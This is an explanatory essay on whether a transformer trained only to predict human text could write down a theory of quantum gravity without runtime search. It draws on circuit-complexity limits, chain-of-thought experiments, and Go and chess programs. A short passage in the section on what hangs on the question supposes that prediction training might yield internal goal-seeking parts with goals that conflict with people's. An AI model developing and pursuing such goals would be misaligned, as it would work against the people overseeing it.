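# Could a transformer trained on human text solve an open problem such as quantum gravity without searching at runtime?

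## What exactly is being asked?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Almost all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. People have long disagreed about whether this kind of prediction can take a machine beyond the knowledge of the people whose writing it learned from. The hardest test is a problem no human has solved, and the usual example is quantum gravity. Could a transformer that has only learned to predict human text write down the solution to such a problem without trying out and judging candidate answers while it runs?

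Some of the disagreement over this question disappears, or at least shifts to other questions, once it is clear what the transformer does at each step and how much of that counts as search.

### Tokens, layers and training

A small program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers; the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from earlier positions into the list at each position, and a second operation then reworks each list separately. After the final layer, the network turns the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run through the network is called a forward pass. It contains no loop, so every question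 goes through the same number of layers, however hard it is.

A program generates text by sampling. It picks one token from the table of probabilities, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the extended text. In the new pass, attention can use the lists of numbers from earlier positions, but only to carry information from a lower layer to a higher one. A result that took every layer to compute can therefore reach the lowest layers only through the token just written. This is one reason it matters whether a model is allowed to write things down before it answers.

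Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers that govern these operations. The procedure runs the network on a passage written by a person and finds the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 for p = 1/2 and 6.9 for p = 1/1000. Gradient descent then changes each adjustable number slightly, in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the procedure repeats on more text, trillions of tokens of it for recent models. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so when the passage is a crank's refutation of Einstein, the network is trained to predict the crank's next word.

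Saying that a transformer "has only learned to predict" describes its training but leaves open what its layers compute in order to predict well. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that concluding from the training task that the network can only do something shallow confuses two levels of description. At the level of the task, the essay argues, a human brain is also a predictor, of its next sense impression. The distinction between the task and the computation holds whether or not one accepts that comparison.

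### One puzzle, four set-ups

The same network can answer a question under very different conditions, as the Game of 24 shows. The player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Yao and colleagues, gives the example 4, 9, 10, 13, with the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). There are 24 ways to order four numbers, 4³ = 64 ways to choose the three operations between them, and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) gives nearly 13,000, presumably because it counts differently. An ordinary program can try all of them in a moment on either count, and anyone who can do arithmetic can check the result.

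In the *single pass*, the answer must be readable from one forward pass. A pass yields probabilities for one token, so the question has to be one that a single token can answer, such as whether 4, 9, 10 and 13 can make 24. The model answers correctly if it gives the right one of "yes" and "no" the higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a fair test would need many sets of numbers. A theory of quantum gravity does not fit into one token, so in this set-up one could at most ask a question about such a theory, for instance whether a given equation belongs to it.

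In *direct writing*, the model writes its final answer token by token, with no scratch work and no second attempt. Suppose it has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. If every number, sign and bracket is one token, the answer (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) takes eleven tokens and therefore eleven forward passes. The model can't change a token once it has written it. If it starts with (4 + 9), it has 13, 10 and 13 left to combine, and no arithmetic turns those into 24.

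With *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, the model may write intermediate text before its answer. In Yao and colleagues' version for this puzzle, it writes three equations, noting the numbers still to use: 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10; 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6; 4 × 6 = 24. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the network doesn't have to work out again which numbers remain.

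In the *outer loop*, a separate program queries the model many times and processes the replies. *Tree of Thoughts* is an example. Its program prompts the model for possible next equations, then prompts it to rate whether the numbers left after each one can reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the promising equations and repeats the process until it has a sequence of three. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search visited about 70 positions per puzzle and queried the model four times at each. That is about 280 calls, compared with one for writing the solution directly.

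Writing out reasoning steps is different from choosing among them, though people often confuse the two. Scores from that time show the difference, although the models are long out of date. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that direct answers succeeded on 6% of a set of relatively hard games. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) repeats a result from Yao and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with written reasoning scored 4%. These figures come from different papers, so the two-point difference shouldn't be treated as meaningful. The tree search did much better than either method. So a model can write out its steps and gain nothing on a problem where choosing among steps helps a lot.

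### Which of these do without search?

From here on, runtime search means generating candidate answers or steps while the system is in use, evaluating them, and continuing from the better ones. A single forward pass does not do this. It produces one set of probabilities for the next token and ends. The layers may compare a few alternatives along the way, but the comparison has to end by the last layer, whether or not it has found one that works.

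There is a good but arguable case that direct writing involves no search. The model produces a single text and takes nothing back. Sampling does choose among tokens, but by how likely each is to come next, not by whether it leads to 24. Some systems have instead used beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts going and drops the less probable ones. That has the form of a search, even if the score measures likelihood and not correctness, and it belongs with the outer loop. Length also makes the case harder to judge. The answer to the puzzle is eleven tokens long, whereas a physical theory with its derivations would fill dozens of pages, and each page would be input for the pages after it. A model writing such a paper directly would be doing its working in the answer itself, so at that length direct writing is hard to distinguish from written reasoning.

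Written reasoning counts as "without runtime search" only if the text does not itself try candidates and reject them. The three equations above reach the goal without a false start. But the model could instead have written that 4 + 9 = 13, that this leaves 10, 13 and 13, that those numbers don't lead to the goal, and that it should start again from 13 − 9. That would be runtime search carried out in text, even though the network and the sampling are the same in both cases. A model doesn't need special training to write this way, because people also write down their false starts in notebooks and forum threads, though seldom in journals.

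An outer loop that scores and selects outputs is runtime search, so the question is about a single forward pass, direct writing, and written reasoning that doesn't backtrack. Some argue that hard problems cannot be solved without search somewhere, but this does not rule out the search happening during training.

### Why quantum gravity

General relativity, Einstein's theory, describes gravity as the shape of space and time. Quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Quantum technologies and artificial intelligence shaking the very foundations of science*, general relativity works extremely well at large scales and quantum mechanics at the smallest. Physicists have not managed to unite them. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, a Spanish news report, describes the usual approach, which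 is to fix a background spacetime and apply quantum rules to the small ripples on it. The smallest units of these ripples would be gravitons. This works at low energies, but when physicists push the calculation further, they get infinities. For the other forces, they can absorb the infinities into a few measured constants, a technique called renormalisation. Gravity would need ever more constants, and the theory would stop predicting anything.

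A theory of quantum gravity would have to do better than this and still agree with both older theories where they hold. The leading candidates are string theory and loop quantum gravity. According to *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a Science 2.0 article by a physicist, physicists lack experimental evidence to show which candidate, if any, is right. "Solving" quantum gravity can thus mean writing down the correct theory or showing that it is correct. The question about transformers is mainly about writing it down.

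The problem became a test for AI through an older argument about novelty. In late 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed over whether GPT-3 was a step toward AI that could do science. Ngo asked what it would mean if a successor could recombine sentences coherently enough to hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether the successor would be repeating points it had read on the Internet or making new ones that no professor had ever made. Repeating points, he thought, takes no ability to do science. Ngo replied that it would be very hard to verify that the points were new, and that most professors might not meet that standard themselves. An unsolved physics problem at least removes the doubt about whether the model had read the answer somewhere, because nobody has written it down, unless in scattered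 pieces.

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in Cambridge that training a system to clone human text would not lead to new physics. The open question, he said, was "what do we have to do in addition to a language model" to get there, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* reports. On 24 September 2025, in a conversation in Berlin, he proposed quantum gravity as a test that a language model might pass. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, had joined by live link. Deutsch had long held that brute-force training alone cannot produce a mind, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem, "but it still just looked like a language model output", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO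 Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him. Asked whether that would count as general intelligence, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Deutsch conceded less than the headlines suggested. He agreed about what success would prove, but did not say there whether prediction could achieve it. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*, he describes science as "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them". Guessing produces candidates and criticism evaluates them, which is a kind of search, so someone with this view can accept Altman's test and still expect that any machine that passes it will have searched. Altman's condition concerns only the output, but a model that can tell a story about the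 problems it was thinking about does not sound like one that reached its answer in a single pass.

### What hangs on it, and what the premise leaves out

Whether a machine needs search to solve quantum gravity matters because it bears on whether the machine would have goals. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed how "consequentialist" various systems are, which roughly means how far they choose among possible futures to reach a preferred one. Yudkowsky rated game-playing programs with built-in tree search as more consequentialist than most human behaviour, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text predictor, as far less. If prediction alone could solve quantum gravity, we might get hard science from a system that pursues no goals and so has none that conflict with ours. That hope looks much weaker if the problem requires sufficiently general search. It may be too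 optimistic even if prediction is enough. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training for pure prediction would probably eventually produce internal parts that steer towards particular outcomes.

The frontier models of 2026 fall outside the question's premise. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 learned from prediction alone. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's own attempts and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After this training, the model's output probabilities are no longer estimates of what a human would write next. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word but will often write a different punchline, because its training has taught it not to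 swear. Today's models, including the systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026, also reason at length before they answer, and that text can contain as many rejected attempts as the problem takes.

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who gave Stanford as his affiliation, posted a preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he spent months on it with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens. According to Xataka, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London with a rival theory, denies that it resolves any of the big open problems. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the mathematician Peter Woit dismissed it as a "publicity stunt".

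The method is clearer than the result. Xataka reports that the paper is 54 pages long, while IO+ reports 83. At roughly a thousand tokens a page, the model processed several thousand tokens for every one in the finished paper, though some were no doubt the same text reread. Exame also reports how Chandrasekaran described his method in October, when discussing another project. The scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents calculate, explore alternative approaches and revise arguments over successive attempts. This process is an outer loop that includes a physicist. The theory's success or failure would not show whether prediction is enough.

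Developers first train a frontier model to predict text and add the reinforcement learning afterwards, so the kind of network the question asks about still exists as an early stage of every such model.

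## How much can a transformer work out before it writes anything?

The largest GPT-3 does hundreds of billions of multiplications for every token, but it does them in only 96 layers, and within a layer nearly everything happens at the same time. How much a forward pass can work out therefore depends on both the amount of arithmetic and how many steps have to wait for the result of an earlier step.

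The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row. Four people could instead add the numbers in pairs, then two of them could add the four sums in pairs, and one could do the last addition. This still takes seven additions, but the serial depth is only three. Some problems don't seem to allow this. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Extra helpers speed up an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in independently, but in a hard one they mostly have to wait, because each blank depends on others.

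Complexity theorists study serial depth with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

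The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n and whose depth stays under one limit for all n. Each gate can read any number of bits at once, so these circuits can do more than their limited depth suggests. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), they can count, add up n numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

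### Why a forward pass stays shallow

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer's forward pass can compute only functions in TC⁰. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the network stores only c × log₂ n bits at each position, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. That is enough to record a token's position, since numbering the 2,048 positions that GPT-3 could read takes 11 bits, but not enough to copy a long text into one position.

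The proof replaces the network with a circuit, piece by piece, starting with lookup tables. A string of c × log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a lookup table can do any operation on it. In the circuit, NOT gates first supply the flipped bits, and then one AND gate detects each possible value. For each output bit, OR gates combine the results for the values that should make that bit 1. These three layers give the table a depth of 3, whatever the operation is.

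Attention at one position then takes four stages. First, the circuit scores that position against every other, with one table per pair, all working at the same time (depth 3). Second, it adds up the scores (depth a). Third, it divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the information stored at the other position (depth 3). Fourth, it adds up the products (depth a). After attention, a last table reworks the information at each position (depth 3), so one layer has depth 9 + 2a. Turning the tokens into numbers at the start adds another 3, so a network with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d.

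For 96 layers that is 867 + 192a. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula, because a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer has the same limit. Parallelism also makes it practical to train on so much text, so the limit may be unavoidable for models trained at that scale.

The result does not depend much on how precisely the network stores its numbers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. At lower precision, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks fall into a smaller class, AC⁰, if they use a constant number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. AC⁰ circuits have no majority gates, and mathematicians have proved, without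 assuming any conjecture, that these circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A text lists a series of swaps, and the task is to work out the final order. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, while doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CABDE. If the text instead listed turns of a dial, each by some number of notches, adding them up would be enough, because their order doesn't affect the result.

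Combining the swaps in pairs still saves depth, as it did with the sums above. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement, and two neighbouring rearrangements combine into another, so ten rounds of pairing reduce a list of 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement. Ten rounds might well fit into 96 layers. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for this method.

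A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 makes it very unlikely that a cleverer method could handle every list with the same depth. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. Barrington showed that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a question about rearranging five objects. If one pass could follow the cups through lists of any length, TC⁰ would therefore equal NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The argument works only for five or more objects, and a constant-depth circuit can solve the problem for four or fewer.

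Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem, using arbitrary rearrangements in place of single swaps. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each step solved the problem. To test whether the intermediate results had helped only by teaching these networks more, the researchers trained another set to predict the same results without ever reading them back. That set did not learn the task well either, so the networks needed the written results while working on the answer.

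### What written tokens add

If a model writes the new arrangement after each swap, each pass only has to look up the result of applying the next swap to the latest arrangement. The list of swaps can then be much longer than the network is deep.

Li and colleagues generalized this by proving that a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, one for the output of each gate. The numbers that mark each position in the text also encode which gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, the second operation in the layer combines them, and the network writes the result. The next pass can read that result in its lowest layer, so the network's full depth is available again for the next gate.

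How much this helps depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that about log n tokens add very little. A number proportional to n is enough to follow the cups, or any other system that moves between a fixed number of states. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n.

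A few tokens add so little because log₂ n tokens, each a zero or a one, can form only n different texts, and a circuit can examine all of them in parallel. So a single pass can in principle consider many candidates at once, provided that a few layers are enough to judge each one. The 7,680 expressions in the Game of 24 should be checkable this way, since each takes only three operations to evaluate. The 2023 models that answered directly, and got 6% right, had evidently not learned to do so. This kind of checking soon becomes infeasible as the candidates get longer, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ strings of just twenty tokens.

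These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The construction by Li and colleagues builds the circuit into the position markers, so whoever sets it up must already know the method. Merrill and Sabharwal also rely on small changes to the standard architecture. The limits on a single pass need none of these allowances, because they hold for every possible setting of the weights.

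Direct writing gets part of this benefit, since every token of the answer brings another forward pass. He and colleagues point out that these extra passes don't help if the answer has a fixed length. The final order of five cups is five letters, so the model gets five passes whether the list contains ten swaps or ten million. If the question asks for the order after every swap, the answer contains the intermediate results, so a model can solve the problem by direct writing.

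A physics paper lies in between. The model makes about 50,000 passes to write fifty pages, and it can do some of its working in the derivations. But physicists leave most of their algebra out of their papers, so a model that writes like them can't do that algebra on the page. They also put the main result in the abstract, so a model that wrote in the usual order would have to state its theory within the first few hundred tokens and derive it afterwards. Asking for the derivation first would help.

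### What trained models do without written reasoning

The theorems so far compare what different kinds of transformer could do. He et al. ask what a particular trained model can still do without its written reasoning. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of some fixed depth and size can reach on it. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning, but before it answers, we replace that text with something that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or the question repeated. The replacement and the final pass together form a shallow circuit, so the model's accuracy can't be higher than the ceiling. This holds however the developers trained the model, including by reinforcement learning.

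If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing at the rearrangement problem on long random lists. The lists are drawn from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called A₅, so a guess is right one time in sixty. The proof disguises a list by inserting random rearrangements that cancel out, apart from one at each end. The disguised list is completely random, but its result reveals the result of the original. If a circuit did even slightly better than chance on random lists, running it on many disguised copies in parallel and comparing the tallies of its answers would solve every list, which is impossible if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

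Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. Networks trained to write out the running result scored 100% on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance. Networks also trained with reinforcement learning scored 71–80% with their reasoning and again fell to chance without it.

Networks that never wrote anything could follow only a limited number of rearrangements, and the limit rose with depth. They tracked about 8 with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The longest list in the test was close to that last length, so the real limit for eight layers may be higher. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the limit by slightly less than four. In theory, the limit could grow much faster if networks combined neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, because every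 few extra layers could then double it.

Other results from the same experiments show that training often fails to find solutions that a network's depth allows. One task used a different set of 60 operations, for which a constant-depth circuit can solve lists of any length. Networks without written steps got only a quarter of these lists right at length 128, because training had not found that circuit. Networks trained to write down only some of the running results did no better than chance. A network that can follow thirty rearrangements in one pass surely has enough depth to follow a few between written results, so the theorem doesn't explain this failure. More likely, the networks couldn't learn the skipped steps.

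He and colleagues then put the same problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion adjustable numbers. The prompt described an object being turned and listed where each turn would lead from every orientation. With its full reasoning, the largest model named the final orientation correctly for 62% of lists with four turns and 29% of lists with eight. Without reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any length. The models most likely failed because nothing in their training had taught them to track the turns without writing out the steps, rather than because of the depth limit in the theorem. A list of four turns is far too short for that limit to matter in a model with dozens of layers, and the models did just as badly on operations that a shallow circuit can handle.

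Mathematics problems give a more useful picture of what models can do in one pass, because models are trained to solve them. The researchers took four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, replaced their reasoning with filler and made them answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model retained the most accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for American school students, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points, and with no reasoning text at all it solved none of the problems.

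In another test, Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its reasoning on the AIME problems and answered 33% correctly. That half already stated the right answer in 38% of cases, so the model mostly read off answers it had already written and seldom worked out the missing half.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three older models that had no special training in reasoning. Each model answered first with a limit of 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH, which leaves room for little more than an answer, and then with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. The questions came from four sets, with 800 from each: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps), MATH (competition problems), and MMLU and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge). The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

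| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 / 73.6 | 4.7 / 63.3 | 68.8 / 71.3 | 82.2 / 85.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 / 91.1 | 16.8 / 84.3 | 74.1 / 78.7 | 90.5 / 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 / 93.8 | 31.9 / 87.3 | 82.0 / 84.4 | 94.5 / 95.2 |

Writing out their reasoning made the models far more accurate on the mathematics but barely more accurate on the knowledge questions. Within a test, accuracy without written reasoning fell steadily as the questions needed more steps that depended on earlier ones, while accuracy with it hardly changed. Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen the multiple-choice questions in training, in which case the high scores are weak evidence of what one pass can compute.

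On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, reasoning before answering raised the larger Qwen model's score from 62% to 85% but lowered the smaller one's from 74% to 46%. Writing a program directly is a special case, because the answer is a procedure that another machine carries out. A physical theory is a little like a program, since its equations can fit on a page but working out what they imply can take decades.

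In the Qwen-2.5 family, the larger model solved nearly twice as many mathematics problems without written reasoning as the smaller one, so size helps. Newer training may help less. Qwen3-32B came out about seven months later and was trained heavily in reasoning, but its 33% on MATH-500 without written reasoning is close to Qwen-2.5-32B's 32% on MATH. This single comparison is weak evidence, because the two tests use different selections of problems and a model trained to reason first may do worse when forced to answer at once. All these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which can probably do more in one pass. Still, the smaller models have around thirty layers and fail most school problems that take two to eight steps, so one layer clearly isn't enough for each step of reasoning.

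### What the theorems leave open

None of these measurements confirms the theorems directly, because the theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve the hard problems when the input is short. A related theorem by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, which doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture, lets us calculate how long the input must be before failure is guaranteed. For the smaller Qwen model, Kurtulush finds that this takes a prompt of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, far longer than any real prompt. It is still reasonable to think that serial depth limits real models, but the evidence comes from experiments, in which accuracy falls as the number of steps increases.

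The theorems also concern the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues argue that many important tasks are inherently serial, including predicting how colliding particles move. Physicists have shown that billiard balls bouncing off one another can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting them would be a shortcut for all computation. Liu and colleagues count a task as serial only if its depth must grow faster than any power of log n, which is a stricter standard than the one for the cups. They add that most cases in practice may still have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

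Another of their qualifications matters more for scientific discovery. Some problems are so hard that the total amount of computation is the obstacle, whatever order the steps come in. Finding a theory among all the possible ones may be such a problem. If so, written reasoning would remove the limit on depth, but the model would still have far too many candidates to check.

A more basic difficulty is that quantum gravity is a single question, whereas the cups are a family of problems with endless lists, and a circuit has to get every list right. If physicists ever find the answer to quantum gravity, it will be a particular text. A circuit that always outputs the same text needs hardly any depth, because it only has to find its position in the text and look up the next token.

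Complexity theorists have long known about this loophole. Merrill and Sabharwal give an extreme example. No algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a family of very shallow circuits can do it if circuit number n only has to handle program number n, because each circuit can have the right answer built in. Such a family exists even though nobody could build it. He et al. encounter the same loophole when they define their ceiling. At any single input length, a large enough circuit can hold a table of all the answers, so they have to fix the size and depth before letting the length grow.

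Storage would not be a problem either. Fifty pages, at a thousand tokens a page and about 15 bits a token, take up less than 100 kilobytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over three million times as much. A shallow network would need an impossibly large number of weights to handle every case of a serial problem, as Liu and colleagues say, but it needs only one stored entry to handle a single case.

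The theorems therefore limit what a transformer can work out during a pass, but not what its weights can already hold. If the weights held the theory of quantum gravity, the transformer could write it down with no search and very little serial depth. Circuit theory doesn't answer whether training could put the theory there when no text contains it.

The weights might also hold only part of the work, and the depth a problem demands at runtime depends on how much they hold. Suppose the shortest derivation of the theory from known physics has a thousand steps that depend on one another, and the model has learned the result of step 990 in training. Only the last ten steps then remain. Even ten may be too many for one pass, judging by the school arithmetic, but a model writing directly could spread them over the lines of its answer.

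## Must the search happen at runtime, or can training do it beforehand?

A network's weights can hold a theory of quantum gravity only after training has found it. Some people doubt that training on text could do this, because they think hard scientific problems can be solved only by producing candidate solutions and testing them. Board-game programs are useful for examining this view because researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how much worse it plays.

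### Why hard problems might require search

In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky described solving a hard problem as finding an input x, such as a plan, a molecule or a set of equations, for which S(R(x)) is high. The function R gives the result of x, and S scores that result. He said he would learn something new and exciting about intelligence if someone showed him that such problems were not search problems.

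For quantum gravity, x would be a set of equations, R(x) would be what they imply, and S would measure how well those implications fit the experiments and the two older theories. Almost every possible x scores badly. A language model, however, chooses text by how likely a person is to write it. The two measures agree fairly well on questions that people have already answered, because people mostly write down answers that passed some test. On an unsolved problem, the most likely text is one of the existing proposals, and nobody has shown that any of them is right.

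Suppose developers train a language model on medical textbooks and ask it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A sceptic expects it to repeat what people have said about curing the disease. The sceptic can grant that a network might output a real cure directly, but only if training had already given it some internal representation of that cure. Otherwise, something has to search for the cure by working through many logical steps and narrowing down the possibilities.

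One reply is that training is itself a search. Gradient descent produces a network, scores its predictions and moves on to a slightly better one, so Yudkowsky's formula fits if x stands for the weights. But this search scores the weights on how well they predict existing text, and never tests a theory of gravity. It would find the right theory only if having that theory helped the network predict the text.

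Another reply is that the number of steps to an answer depends on the concepts one starts with. Summing the numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, but only three operations with the formula n(n + 1)/2. A network trained on all of medicine might form better concepts than doctors have, and so might find in a single inference a cure that would take them many steps. This could be true of some open problems, but nobody knows whether Alzheimer's disease or quantum gravity is one of them.

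In a third reply, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he thinks reflex-like thinking could achieve very hard things if it were scaled up far enough. He defines a reflex by the kind of thinking involved, regardless of the action it produces. For example, a person reaches into a transparent pipe for a sandwich without comparing plans, while some monkeys may have to experiment to get the food (he isn't sure the monkey story is true). His critics answer that a system able to do new science must contain a clever search somewhere, so a reflex that powerful would no longer be a reflex. Shah himself expects AI systems to do some searching before they get that far, because searching is more efficient.

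### Go and chess without the search

Board games have the form that Yudkowsky described. The input x is a move, R(x) is the game that follows, and S is the final result. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it combined a neural network with a search.

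The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A separate program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times per move in the first version. Each exploration starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the evaluations found so far beyond that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The program therefore tries moves with a high P first, and the evaluations count for more as visits accumulate. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After all the explorations, the program is most likely to play the moves with the most visits.

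Training then makes the network imitate the search. If a move received a share π of the search's visits and the network gives it probability p, that move adds −π ln p to the penalty. The penalty for predicting text has the same form, where the whole share goes to the token that a person wrote. A second part of the penalty, (z − v)², compares the network's forecast v with the game's result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network guides a stronger search, whose choices become the next targets.

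This training led the program to prefer some corner sequences that were new to professional players. Such discoveries came from an enormous amount of search. At roughly 200 moves a game, the first version explored more than 1.5 trillion continuations over its 4.9 million training games.

DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days on 29 million games, then measured its strength with and without search. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, at five seconds a move. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Still, the network alone was rated only 89 points below the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which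 ran a search on 176 graphics processors. So training had replaced much of the runtime search, but far from all of it.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) tested whether a transformer, a different kind of network from AlphaGo Zero's, could learn the results of another program's search in chess. The researchers collected about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, a chess website. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced estimates for 15.3 billion moves and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

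The largest transformer had 16 layers and 270 million adjustable numbers, and it learned to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given move. To play, a program ran it once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and chose the move with the highest prediction. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have solved most of them from memory, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

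Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that the transformer might have failed to win, that programs punish its occasional blunders more severely, and that people and programs rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Stockfish could also choose among the transformer's five best moves when all of them seemed almost certain to win. Scoring 30 moves to pick the best is itself a search, though only one move deep.

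Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's, allows a cleaner test because part of its network gives a probability for every move in one forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues compared all these systems on one scale by running a tournament. The table includes AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. When searching, AlphaZero and Leela each explored 400 continuations per move.

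| System | Likeliest move from one pass | Best of all legal moves, one pass each | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
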